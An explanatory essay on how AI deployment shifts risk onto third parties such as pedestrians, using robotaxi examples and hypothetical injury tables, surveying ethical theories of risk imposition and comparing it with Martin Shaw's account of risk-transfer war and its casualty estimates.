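# How AI deployment shifts risk onto people who cannot object, and what could give them a say

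## What does it mean to shift AI risk onto a third party?

Whoever deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system also determines, knowingly or not, who will suffer if it fails. That is sometimes the decision-maker, but often it is a passer-by, someone in another country, or someone not yet born. A *risk transfer* is a choice that lowers the risk or cost for those who decide or benefit and raises the risk for others, compared with an available alternative. People made such choices in war and industry long before AI, and much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from those fields.

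Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts the people whom a risk concerns into decision-makers, beneficiaries and the risk-exposed. One person can hold several of these roles at once, and some combinations are ethically more troubling than others. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the scheme to AI, and one of their two worked examples is the robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself. In a simple case, one company has written the driving software and runs the service, a passenger sits in the back, a cyclist rides alongside, a pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead, and a regulator has allowed the car onto the street.

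Douglas and colleagues use terms from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff to describe who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk. The company decides how the car drives. Its relation to the passenger is paternalist, because the passenger both gets the ride and bears the risk of a crash. Its relation to the pedestrian is a negative externality, because the company earns the fare while the pedestrian bears a risk and gets no benefit. A regulator that allots benefits and risks without sharing in either has an adjudicatory relation to everyone on the street. The company that decides can also take on the risk itself, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of users of its coding assistant GitHub Copilot if what they made with it infringed copyright.

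The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. Douglas and colleagues treat the two as one company in the robotaxi case for simplicity, but they are often separate in other cases. A *user* has chosen to use the system, as the robotaxi passenger has. A *third party* bears some of the system's risk but did not build it, buy it or choose to use it. A patient whose surgeon operates with an AI-designed tool never uses the software, but does not fit this description neatly because the patient stands to gain from the operation, while the pedestrian gains nothing from the robotaxi ride.

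An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A buyer who hears about bad brakes pays less or buys another car, so the manufacturer loses money, but a pedestrian is not a customer and cannot respond this way. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to spend less on preventing such harm than prevention is worth to society, unless liability or regulation makes the companies bear the cost. They assume that companies are purely profit-driven in order to study a bad case, though they do not find this assumption plausible.

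A burden can be both an externality and a transfer, but the two ideas differ. "Externality" refers to where the burden lies, while "transfer" means that it has moved, which always involves comparing two states of affairs.

### Risk and danger

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called possible damage a *risk* when it may follow from one's own decision and a *danger* when it comes from outside. This distinction helps explain why the company and the pedestrian may talk past each other. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) illustrates it with a sixteenth-century Atlantic crossing. Pirates are equally likely to attack everyone aboard, but a sailor who signs on knowing about them takes a risk, while a slave forced aboard faces a danger instead.

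Paaßen and colleagues apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to AI. The practitioner who chooses to use a system takes a risk, while the people its outputs affect face a danger. For Luhmann, trust applies only to taking risks, so Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask affected people to "trust" the AI. Those people can still be critical of the institutions that use it.

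Technology can turn what Luhmann calls a danger into a risk by giving people a decision to make. Once umbrellas are easy to get, for example, a person who goes out without one has decided to risk getting wet. Driving software similarly turns drivers' habits into decisions. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a patent for an automated car travelling between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, it gives the truck more room and the small car less, probably because hitting a truck would do more damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. This, Goodall writes, "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent". Human drivers also edge away from trucks, but mostly by instinct, whereas an automated car's engineer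 may have made the choice years before the crash. The engineer's company has then taken a risk in Luhmann's sense, while the driver of the small car still faces a danger.

Luhmann's "danger" covers both earthquakes and other people's decisions, which limits its use here because people can object only to the decisions. Those who make decisions and those harmed often disagree about which of the two caused the harm. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses Luhmann's idea of an "attribution conflict" to study the dispute over what caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami is a natural event, but people decide how high to build a sea wall. An AI developer who calls a crash a freak event plays down its own decisions in the same way as a plant operator who blames the tsunami.

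### Transfer and total

Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of a bad event by its severity. In Goodall's example, a reactor has a 0.01 percent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, so the expected loss is one life. This method lets people compare very different dangers, but the result omits whose life is at risk.

Suppose a robotaxi company changes the way its cars brake and swerve. Before the change, the cars injure an average of 10 occupants and 10 pedestrians per million trips. Afterward, they injure 2 occupants and 14 pedestrians. Total injuries have dropped from 20 to 16, so the company can truthfully say its cars are safer, but pedestrians suffer 40 percent more injuries. The change has shifted risk from occupants to pedestrians, even though it reduced the total.

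Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a starker version in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, then 50 die now, 40 of them pedestrians. Koopman and Widen conclude that a single net figure cannot define acceptable safety. They would have engineers satisfy a set of constraints, which may include limits on total risk and on harm to a particular group. A limit on harm to one group can leave more people hurt overall. In the smaller example, a city that forbids the design change protects four pedestrians but leaves eight more occupants hurt. Whether the pedestrians' complaint outweighs the harm to those occupants is a moral question about consent and domination.

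A defect can also make everyone less safe without transferring any risk, as when it raises injuries from 10 to 14 in both groups. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) separates these cases in its list of ways an AI assistant can go wrong. In some, the developer or the user gains at society's expense, for example by creating undue risk, while in another the system harms society and nobody gains. The second kind of failure is easier to fix, at least as far as motives go, because no one benefits from keeping it.

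It also matters how much the groups overlap. If everyone in the city rode and walked in equal measure, each person's own risk would fall when the total fell from 20 to 16, and the case for calling this a transfer would be much weaker. The complaint is much stronger when the groups overlap little. Goodall worries that if cars keep a longer distance behind vehicles likely to do heavy damage in a crash, there could be disproportionately more collisions with small, cheap cars, whose owners may mostly be poor.

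### Compared with what?

The example's conclusion depends on the first pair of numbers, 10 and 10. The table below keeps the new design at 2 injured occupants and 14 injured pedestrians per million trips, 16 in all, and varies only the alternative. All figures are hypothetical.

| Alternative | Occupants | Pedestrians | Total | Effect of choosing the new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's previous design | 10 | 10 | 20 | Risk moves to pedestrians; the total falls |
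| Human-driven taxis | 12 | 18 | 30 | Both groups are safer |
| No robotaxis; passengers take the bus | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both groups are less safe |
| A safer design the company could have used | 3 | 9 | 12 | Risk moves to pedestrians; the total rises |

The same car on the same street can be a transfer of risk, an improvement for all or a general rise in danger, depending on which row is used as the baseline. Companies favour the comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that Waymo and Cruise, two American robotaxi companies, both based their public safety case mainly on doing better than human drivers, and that a comparable human baseline is difficult to establish. They also point out that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit. A robotaxi as safe as a human driver could therefore make a city more dangerous if it drew its passengers from buses and trains.

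Injury rates per trip can hide a shift of risk onto third parties. In the table, pedestrians suffer 14 injuries per million trips with the new design, compared with 18 with human-driven taxis. But if cheap robotaxis replaced the old taxis and doubled the number of trips from one million to two million, pedestrian injuries would rise from 18 to 28.

The last row, the safer design left unused, is the hardest for an outsider to fill in, because it requires knowing what the engineers could have done. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) offer a rare measurement in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They simulated an automated car in 683 traffic scenarios, at junctions, merges and on a highway, and had its planning software minimise either the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision.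 Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent.

Measured against the averaging planner, the same figures show a transfer of risk. A company that could have used the averaging planner but shipped the self-regarding one would lower its own car's risk by about 7 to 8 percent and raise everyone else's by about 9 to 29 percent. In these simulations, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict it, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, though the direction of the effect is harder to dismiss.

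The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to admit robotaxis at all should compare them with human drivers and buses. Once a company has decided to deploy, the fair comparison is with the other designs it could have chosen, because the company transfers risk by choosing among them. Those alternatives need some limit, since an engineer can always imagine a safer car at a higher price. Shifting more risk from other people to the car is also not always better. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the planner that considered only other people's risk put so much risk on the car itself that it produced the worst overall result of the three planners.

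### Why people cannot object

A passenger who thinks a taxi is too risky can take another one, but people outside the car may be unable to object for any of four reasons. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

Third parties may not know that they are bearing the risk. In Goodall's example, the driver of the small car sees another car drift slightly closer, but she cannot tell that software moved it toward her lane rather than the truck's.

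Third parties may know everything about a risk and still have no contract or vote. A pedestrian has no fare to withhold, and Douglas and colleagues observe that other road users can stop the company from operating only by campaigning to make it illegal. People across a border don't have even that option. Paaßen and colleagues mention people who live near France or Ukraine and would suffer from an accident at a nuclear plant there, though they never voted on the energy policy behind it. An AI model that a company builds in one country and releases worldwide puts many more people in that position.

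Third parties may be unable to avoid the risk. Residents, for example, have to cross the street. Similarly, Paaßen and colleagues say that when an AI system processes people's data, it becomes part of the institutions they live under and is hard or impossible to avoid in practice.

Some third parties may not exist yet. A person born in 2060 cannot be notified, vote or be paid before a decision made in 2026. Someone alive now has to speak for that person, and there is no way to ask the person whether they were represented well.

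### What having a say consists of

*Voice* is the power of exposed people to influence a decision about risk. It has four components: being told, being heard, being able to refuse, and obtaining redress. An arrangement meant to protect outsiders, such as a damages suit or a citizens' panel, can easily provide some of these without the others, so it helps to ask which ones it provides, to whom, and whether before or after the decision.

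People have been told about a risk if they learn of it in time and in terms they can use, including how the system divides risk between people. Goodall thinks the public might accept the lane-shifting car if its makers were open about how the software divides risk and could justify it. That may be so, but information alone does not change the situation people are in.

People are heard only if a decision-maker is required to receive their objections before deciding, and to answer them. A public meeting about cars that already have permits does not meet this requirement.

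The power to refuse can belong to individuals or to a group. Giving every pedestrian a veto would end all motor traffic, so refusal on a public street has to be collective, for instance through a city's power to ban driverless cars or set conditions on them. Individual refusal is more practical where a system handles one person at a time, as in a hospital or a bank.

Redress comes after the event and includes compensation, correction and changes to the design. It is a form of voice because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to choose differently beforehand. But redress depends on proof. In Goodall's lane example, the additional crashes would show up only in statistics over millions of miles, so no driver of a small car could prove that her crash was one of them.

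## When is it wrong to put someone at risk without their agreement?

Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk of harm. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a cook may set fire to the flat upstairs. Philosophers call this *risk imposition*, whether or not the harm occurs. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk without agreeing to it, nobody could rightly drive or cook. Sune Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), calls this the "Paralysis Problem". Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid the problem, but it could also allow a society to sacrifice a few people for many small gains to others.

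The usual moral constraints on doing harm may rule out much more than driving. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that because everyday actions have large, unforeseeable effects in the long run, anyone who accepts these constraints should try to do as little as possible. They call this conclusion absurd and think it is a bigger problem for people who accept such constraints than for people who judge actions by their consequences.

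One case can test the proposed answers. A deployer gains $50 million from an AI system that gives each of one million outsiders a one-in-a-million chance of death. The outsiders do not use the system, gain nothing from it and never had a say. On average, one of them dies. If their risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people do. The deployer foresees a death but does not intend one, and the distinction between foreseeing and intending a death matters a great deal in the ethics of war.

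According to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the most common proposals for a limit below which a risk of death stops being a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. He adds that people accept risks at these levels, but that this does not make the risks acceptable.

### Counting the total

Judging the system only by its total costs and benefits requires putting a dollar value on a life. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the one death the system is expected to cause counts as a $10 million loss. The system earns $50 million, so on this view it should go ahead, even if the deployer pays the outsiders nothing.

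The best argument for this reasoning is that it works over many decisions. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. About 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. This averaging fails for rare events. Suppose the AI system instead has a one-in-a-million chance of a single failure that kills all million outsiders. The expected loss is still one life, so the verdict is the same, but no run of good decisions elsewhere could make up for that failure. For this reason, Hansson holds that averaging does not apply to nuclear war.

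The method also ignores who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh its health risks, which all fall on the neighbours. The defence that nearly everyone ends up better off over thousands of such decisions is plausible where gains and losses shift from person to person, but much less so where the same people always live beside the factory.

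But concern for individuals does not always favour the outsiders. Hansson also imagines a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and venting would cause 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him. Anyone who agrees has some reason to prefer risks that are spread across many people, and each of the deployer's million outsiders bears a very small risk.

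### Rights with a price

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick started from the view that individuals have rights that no total benefit to society can override. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it stops violating rights, and he found no principled answer. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Because the tradition sets no minimum for harms that are sure to happen, there is no obvious way to set one for harms that are only probable. Nozick was left with three policies for a risky act: prohibit it, permit it if the actor compensates those actually harmed, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone exposed.

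Fear is one of his main reasons for prohibiting some acts outright. A man who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger tells the same man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger pays his victims for their fear, nobody pays the people who were afraid but never attacked.

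A one-in-a-million chance of death frightens almost nobody, so this argument doesn't rule out what the deployer does. But a hundred such deployers would together give each outsider about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, which people might well fear, even though no single deployer caused the fear. Nozick thought it too strict to ban every contributing act, and he admitted that without a central authority nobody could easily decide which ones to allow.

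The remaining option is to pay people for the risk. Suppose each outsider would accept it for at least $10, and the deployer could pay up to $50 per person and still find the project worthwhile. *Full compensation*, just enough to leave a person no worse off, is $10. The deployer then keeps the other $40 per person, or $40 million across a million people. *Market compensation* is whatever the two sides would have agreed in advance, somewhere between $10 and $50. Nozick thought it unfair for the party that imposes on others without asking to keep the whole gain from the exchange. He also thought the best way to discover the market price was to hold the negotiation.

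Paying only after a death costs much less to administer than paying a million people, but the victim cannot enjoy the money. Nozick's solution is to let people sell the right to the payout while they are alive. If the payout is $10 million, an outsider with a one-in-a-million chance of dying could sell that right for at most $10.

This assumes that someone can tell which death the system caused. Hansson compares chemicals that each give cancer to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. If the cancer is otherwise almost unknown, doctors can identify the victims. If the chemical raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, they cannot tell that it has had any effect. A death in a robotaxi collision resembles the rare cancer, but a death from the exhaust of a data centre's generators is more like the lung cancer, so the family would not know to claim.

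Allowing people to infringe rights if they pay compensation also raises the question of what kind of rights these are. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick implicitly relied on restricted natural rights rather than absolute ones, and that this is central to the failure of his argument. Nozick could reply that he never allowed every infringement in exchange for compensation, since he objected that a system allowing this uses people as means. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a stricter rule, that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm exceeding what anyone could realistically repair. But nobody can repair a death, so a strict version of that rule would again forbid almost all ordinary activity.

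### Risks people impose on each other

Drivers do not pay each other for the ordinary dangers of driving. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar Fletcher (1972) explains this by comparing the risks people impose on each other. Two pilots in the same airspace create roughly equal risks of collision, so neither owes the other anything unless one flies carelessly. But a pilot also endangers the homeowners below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so he must pay if he crashes on them. Fletcher derives this from each person's right to as much security as is compatible with equal security for everyone else.

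The right does not include a veto. Fletcher thought that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and that compensation stands in for the security they lose. The deployer may therefore go ahead, but it owes damages for any death because the outsiders impose no similar risk on it. If all million outsiders ran similar systems, the risks would offset and nobody would owe anything for ordinary accidents. Fletcher also excuses a person who could not have known of a danger, and a deployer might plead this excuse after an unforeseeable software fault. Even then, the victim keeps a right to recover, and perhaps a claim to priority in a public insurance scheme.

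Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that this account does not work. Comparing risks requires sorting them into types, and she sees no principled way to do so. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot, which pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, both create "risks from above", but that hardly makes the risks equal. This is a real difficulty when both sides do dangerous things of different kinds, but it hardly affects the case of AI deployment, where the deployer creates almost all the risk.

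Hurd's other objection is stronger. If the wrong lies in unequal security, the survivors suffered it too, so the deployer should pay everyone it exposed to the risk, not only the dead person's family. Hurd finds this unattractive because she thinks an unnoticed risk that never leads to injury leaves nobody worse off ("No harm, no foul"). John Oberdiek disagrees in an article discussed in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. He argues that exposing someone to risk is wrong on its face even if no injury follows, and apart from any distress it causes.

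Slavny (2014) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that reciprocity has no compelling moral rationale and that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who gets the benefits. If the deployer had a safer option, both considerations count against it, so Slavny's considerations and Fletcher's principle both imply that it should pay compensation. They lead to different conclusions when a one-way risk mainly benefits the people who bear it.

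### A fair share of the benefits

In Hansson's proposal, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and benefits are central to deciding what can override it. A rule allowing only risks that benefit the exposed person would stop all traffic, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit most of the people it endangers. Letting each other drive solves that problem, but only for people who impose the same kind of risk on each other.

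Most exchanges are less direct. Suppose you live beside a factory whose product you never use. People near a distant factory use that product, and they bear the risk of making something you use. Hansson's final rule permits such exchanges if the risk belongs to an equitable social system that works to the exposed person's advantage. Equitable here means that each exposed person gets a fair share of the system's advantages. Without this requirement, a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class and leave that class only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

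The deployer fails this test if the test covers only its own system. But it can reply that the outsiders use other companies' AI, whose risks fall on other people, and that everyone benefits overall. Nearly any company could say this if the "system" were defined broadly enough. A system that is fair overall can also contain a pointless risk, such as a design that the deployer could have made safer for a few dollars. Adding Slavny's question about who could have avoided the risk would address such cases. Hansson admits that his rule needs more detail before it can be applied. Still, it requires the deployer to justify exposing this particular person to the risk, as well as to show that the risk is worth taking.

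### Prospects and victims

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, whether an act is wrong depends entirely on whether it can be justified to each person. It is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Contractualists compare individual complaints rather than adding them together, so a million small gains cannot outweigh one person's grave loss. They disagree about at what point to measure a complaint.

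*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the *ex ante* view, which compares people's claims based on their prospects before the outcome is known. Each outsider then objects to a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is equivalent to losing $10 on the earlier assumption. If one owner would receive the whole $50 million, the owner's claim looks far stronger than any outsider's, so deploying the system is permissible. But if ten million shareholders would receive $5 each, every outsider has a stronger claim than any shareholder, so deploying it is not permissible. Money is a crude measure of how much something matters to a person's life, but it is odd that concentrating the profit helps justify the risk.

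A more serious objection involves a lottery. Suppose doctors could save five people in every million by killing one, picked at random, in an experiment. Everyone's chance of survival improves, so nobody seems to have a complaint before the draw. Defenders can reply that the doctors must justify each step separately. Once they have drawn a name, they must justify the killing to a person who now faces certain death, whereas the deployer never picks out a person and then acts against them.

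Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the view has other implications contractualists could not accept, and urges them to judge *ex post*, by the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. A dead outsider's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about lost profit, so deploying the system is wrong if someone will die. But the same reasoning seems to forbid car travel, which also kills people, because no single driver loses as much from a ban as a dead pedestrian loses without one. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends the ex post view as a viable option while conceding that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

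Compensation may soften that result. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer holds that simply banning highly beneficial activities would sacrifice too much, and he expects compensation for the resulting harm to be an important part of any compromise. He argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims are owed compensation. If only the tiny complaint a victim had before the accident counts, it is hard to see why that complaint should grow afterwards.

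Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third option, reducing complaints according to the objective risk instead of the risk as it looks to the decision-maker. Suppose the system's software will always fail to recognise one outsider because of how she walks, and nobody knows who she is. As far as the deployer can tell, each outsider faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. In fact she is almost sure to die if she meets the system, and the others face no danger. She has a $10 complaint on the standard ex ante view but an overwhelming one on the objective view.

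Hurd argues that if physical laws fix every event in advance, an event's objective probability is always zero or one, and risk exists only relative to what someone knows. In that case, every victim would be like the woman with the unusual walk, and the objective view would look much like the ex post one. The objective view could instead rely on the frequencies linking types of event, which Hurd accepts are objective. Someone would then have to say which type each outsider belongs to, which is the sorting problem she raised against Fletcher.

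### Power without harm

All these answers depend on what outsiders lose, gain or risk. Republican political theorists, who define freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power, focus on who decides. Douglas and colleagues adopt Frank Lovett's definition, under which power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective, commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. They also draw on Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of a *dominating risk imposition*, in which the people exposed depend on a more powerful decision-maker and cannot limit or control its ability to put them at risk. By this test, a robotaxi company dominates other road users, except where traffic law limits it, but not the passengers who chose the ride.

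The deployer therefore wrongs the outsiders even if nobody dies, and paying each of them would not change that. The natural objection is that a risk wrongs nobody unless it causes harm. Republican political theorists usually reply that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow.

A harder problem is that clear rules can permit a lot of risk. A well-known law allowing deployers to impose any risk of death up to 1 in 10,000 would constrain them, but it would also let them impose a hundred times the risk they impose here. Another remedy for domination is to let the people exposed to a risk authorise someone to decide for them and hold that person to account. They could then reject such a law. Even so, the idea of domination helps more with the question of who should decide than with how much risk is too much.

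### Changing the case

The verdicts change once the outsiders get something. The table applies each theory to the hypothetical case with three changes, taken separately: each outsider gets a free service worth $20, each receives $20 in advance, or the outsiders can stop the project by a vote.

| Approach | Service worth $20 | $20 in advance | Power to stop it by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Permitted | Permitted; the money only changes hands | No difference |
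| Nozick | Permitted if the service counts as payment | Permitted if $20 is a fair price | A majority cannot sell a dissenter's rights |
| Fletcher | Permitted; damages still due for a death | Permitted; damages due unless the payment settled them | Permitted; damages still due |
| Hansson | Permitted if the share is fair | Permitted if the share is fair | Not enough without a fair share |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Permitted | Permitted | No difference |
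| Contractualism, ex post | Wrong if someone will die | Wrong if someone will die | Wrong, unless the victim personally agreed |
| Domination | Still wrong | Still wrong | The main objection falls away |

Benefits and money address complaints about distribution, and a vote addresses complaints about the deployer's power, but neither addresses both. A deployer that shared the gains fairly, paid compensation for any death and accepted the outsiders' power to refuse would satisfy most of these theories. It would still face an objection under the ex post view, but so do cars. A dissenter who wanted $1,000 and got $20 would still have Nozick's complaint.

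### Substitutes for consent

Agreement from each outsider would remove that complaint too. Warren notes that virtually all natural-rights theorists let clear-headed, informed consent justify what would otherwise violate a person's rights. But a million people will almost never all agree, and Hansson expects a society in which each person has a veto to end in stalemate. If finding each outsider and explaining the system cost $50, that alone would also use up the whole gain.

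Decision-makers may therefore turn to *hypothetical consent*, which is what people would agree to under fair conditions. The answer depends on how one imagines people deciding. An outsider who weighs outcomes by their probability takes the $20, because her expected loss is only $10. An outsider who looks only at the worst possible outcome refuses at any price. Hansson reports that the debate following John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* produced no single rule that everyone in such an imagined bargain would follow. He adds that if a theorist gives them all the same rule, the rule alone determines the result and their agreement adds nothing. Hypothetical consent also leaves out an actual person's ability to ask questions, hold out for better terms or change her mind.

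Market behaviour reflects real choices, but often not those of the people put at risk. Strong sales show that customers accept a product's risks, but the outsiders are not customers. Wages may also mislead. Workers in dangerous jobs often earn more, and an analyst who found that they wanted an extra $10 for each additional one-in-a-million chance of death might conclude that $10 was fair for outsiders too. But the people who take dangerous jobs may be those who mind danger least or need money most. If a deployer went by what people accept, the cheapest place to put its risks would be a poor neighbourhood. Warren also mentions Loren Lomasky's reading of Rawls, on which consent may not count morally when one side has much more power than the other. And a window cleaner who thinks the pay is too low can look for other work, but outsiders did not choose the risk and cannot escape it by changing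 jobs.

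## How do armies transfer the risks of war to civilians?

Civilians in a war zone, like the deployer's million outsiders, did not choose the danger and often cannot get away from it. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), the sociologist Martin Shaw argues that since the 1990s Western governments have fought in ways that protect their own soldiers by raising the danger to civilians and local allies. He calls this *risk-transfer war*.

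The Vietnam War killed nearly 60,000 American soldiers, and American leaders concluded that the public would not accept such losses again. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* describes how the US military then reorganised to avoid its own casualties, with an all-volunteer force from 1973 and new weapons that kept its soldiers at a distance. Shaw told Johnson (2005) in *Globality, War, Revolution* that politicians weigh the risks to soldiers' lives together with the political risks to themselves.

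A government in this position flies its aircraft high, fires from long range and leaves as much of the ground fighting as it can to local forces. Aircrews at high altitude are almost safe from anti-aircraft fire, but Shaw argues that bombing from a distance inevitably leads to targeting errors. Planners know that some bombs will hit families' homes, even if they can't predict which ones, yet governments still describe each case as an accident.

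### Five elements

One of the five elements Shaw identifies in this way of fighting is that enemy soldiers bear the greatest risk of death. He considers this an improvement, because civilians had made up a growing share of war deaths over the twentieth century and precise weapons moved some of the risk back to combatants.

Armies leave much of the danger on the ground to local allies, such as the Kosovo Liberation Army in 1999, the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan in 2001 and Kurdish militias in Iraq in 2003. During the occupation of Iraq, the United States also handed policing to newly trained Iraqis, and in roughly the year to late 2005 insurgents killed more Iraqi police than American soldiers. McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen (2021), in *Remote Warfare*, call supporting local forces with training, intelligence and airpower the dominant method of military engagement this century, and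 they reject the common assumption that it does little harm to civilians.

Western forces also repeatedly kill groups of civilians by mistake, in what Shaw calls small "accidental" massacres. Most kill a handful of people, and some kill 50 to 100. The worst, the bombing of the Amirya shelter in Baghdad in 1991, killed around 400. Nobody specifically intends these deaths, and armies make some effort to avoid them. But planners accept the risk when they choose how to fight, so Shaw calls the transfer of risk to civilians "deliberate and systematic".

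Governments manage the media to limit the political damage from civilian deaths. They want few pictures of victims and no large death totals in circulation. At the start of the war in Afghanistan, the British minister Robin Cook indicated that the campaign would be acceptable because it would kill fewer civilians than the September 11 attacks. Some later estimates put direct deaths at less than half the September 11 toll, but they left out people who died of hunger or exposure.

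Such indirect deaths are Shaw's last element. They do a government less political damage because few people see them happen and they usually have another possible cause, such as a drought or the enemy's own policies. In a later essay, *The Legitimacy of War Today* (E-International Relations), Shaw estimates that the 1991 Gulf War directly killed as few as 3,000 civilians. Perhaps 100,000 or more people died afterwards from disease, after American bombs had destroyed Iraq's infrastructure, or when the Iraqi regime crushed the revolts that the war had provoked. Governments can dispute their responsibility for deaths like these, but not always convincingly. In *Human Toll in Gaza*, Crawford (2025) writes that the war that began in October 2023 "is not a natural disaster", because observers and the Israeli government foresaw and documented what it would do to the population.

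### Counting the dead

Shaw's estimates for four wars, which he rounded, are as follows.

| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Local allies' soldiers | Enemy soldiers | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilians killed indirectly by Western action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | Hundreds? | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | Hundreds? | 1,000 | 500 | Few? |
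| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | Few? | Thousands or tens of thousands? | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | Few? | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | Thousands |

In every row of the table, Western forces directly killed more than ten times as many civilians as they lost soldiers to the enemy. Shaw offers the numbers only as orders of magnitude. The Western losses come from official lists of the dead, but the figures for local allies are guesses, and the low and high estimates for civilians in Afghanistan differ by a factor of ten. The indirect deaths are even less certain. For Afghanistan, the analyst Carl Conetta began with an estimate of 8,000 to 18,000 deaths from starvation, exposure and similar causes, and attributed at least 40 percent of them to the war. The table's figure of 3,200 is 40 percent of the low estimate, and the same share of the high estimate would be 7,200.

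Kosovo is the best-documented case of armies transferring risk to civilians. A committee at the ICTY, the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's bombing and used a figure of about 500 civilian deaths. The Humanitarian Law Center (2026), a human rights group in Belgrade, lists the names of 450 civilians and 305 members of armed forces who were killed. Serbian state television has put the number of civilian deaths at around 2,500, according to Serwer (2023), though Serbia has never made its own list.

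The list of names roughly supports Shaw's figure for civilian deaths but not his figure for enemy soldiers. It has 450 civilians and 275 Yugoslav soldiers and police, whereas Shaw estimated 1,000 enemy military deaths. If the list is close to complete, NATO killed more civilians than enemy soldiers in Kosovo, contrary to Shaw's claim that enemy forces bear most of the risk. The list also includes 29 KLA fighters, who were on NATO's side, and 217 of the civilians were Albanians, whom NATO had gone to war to protect.

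Showing that an army transferred risk to civilians requires comparing how it fought with some alternative, so even perfect casualty figures would not be enough. NATO soldiers would have died in a ground invasion of Kosovo, but tanks and artillery kill civilians too, and nobody knows how many they would have killed. The philosopher David Luban (2011) writes in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that President Clinton clearly would not have intervened if that had required ground troops. A defender of the air war could therefore compare it with doing nothing while Serbian forces went on killing Albanians, about 12,000 of whom they killed by Shaw's estimate. But Shaw's claim is about the choice between ways of fighting, so the relevant alternatives are a ground campaign or more careful bombing from a lower altitude.

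### Foreseen but not intended

Bomber crews who aim at a bridge may foresee, but not intend, the deaths of people nearby. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that this difference matters morally. It permits an otherwise acceptable act with a foreseen bad effect if the person does not intend that effect and the good outweighs it. In war, soldiers may never target civilians, but they may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, if the harm is not out of proportion to the military advantage.

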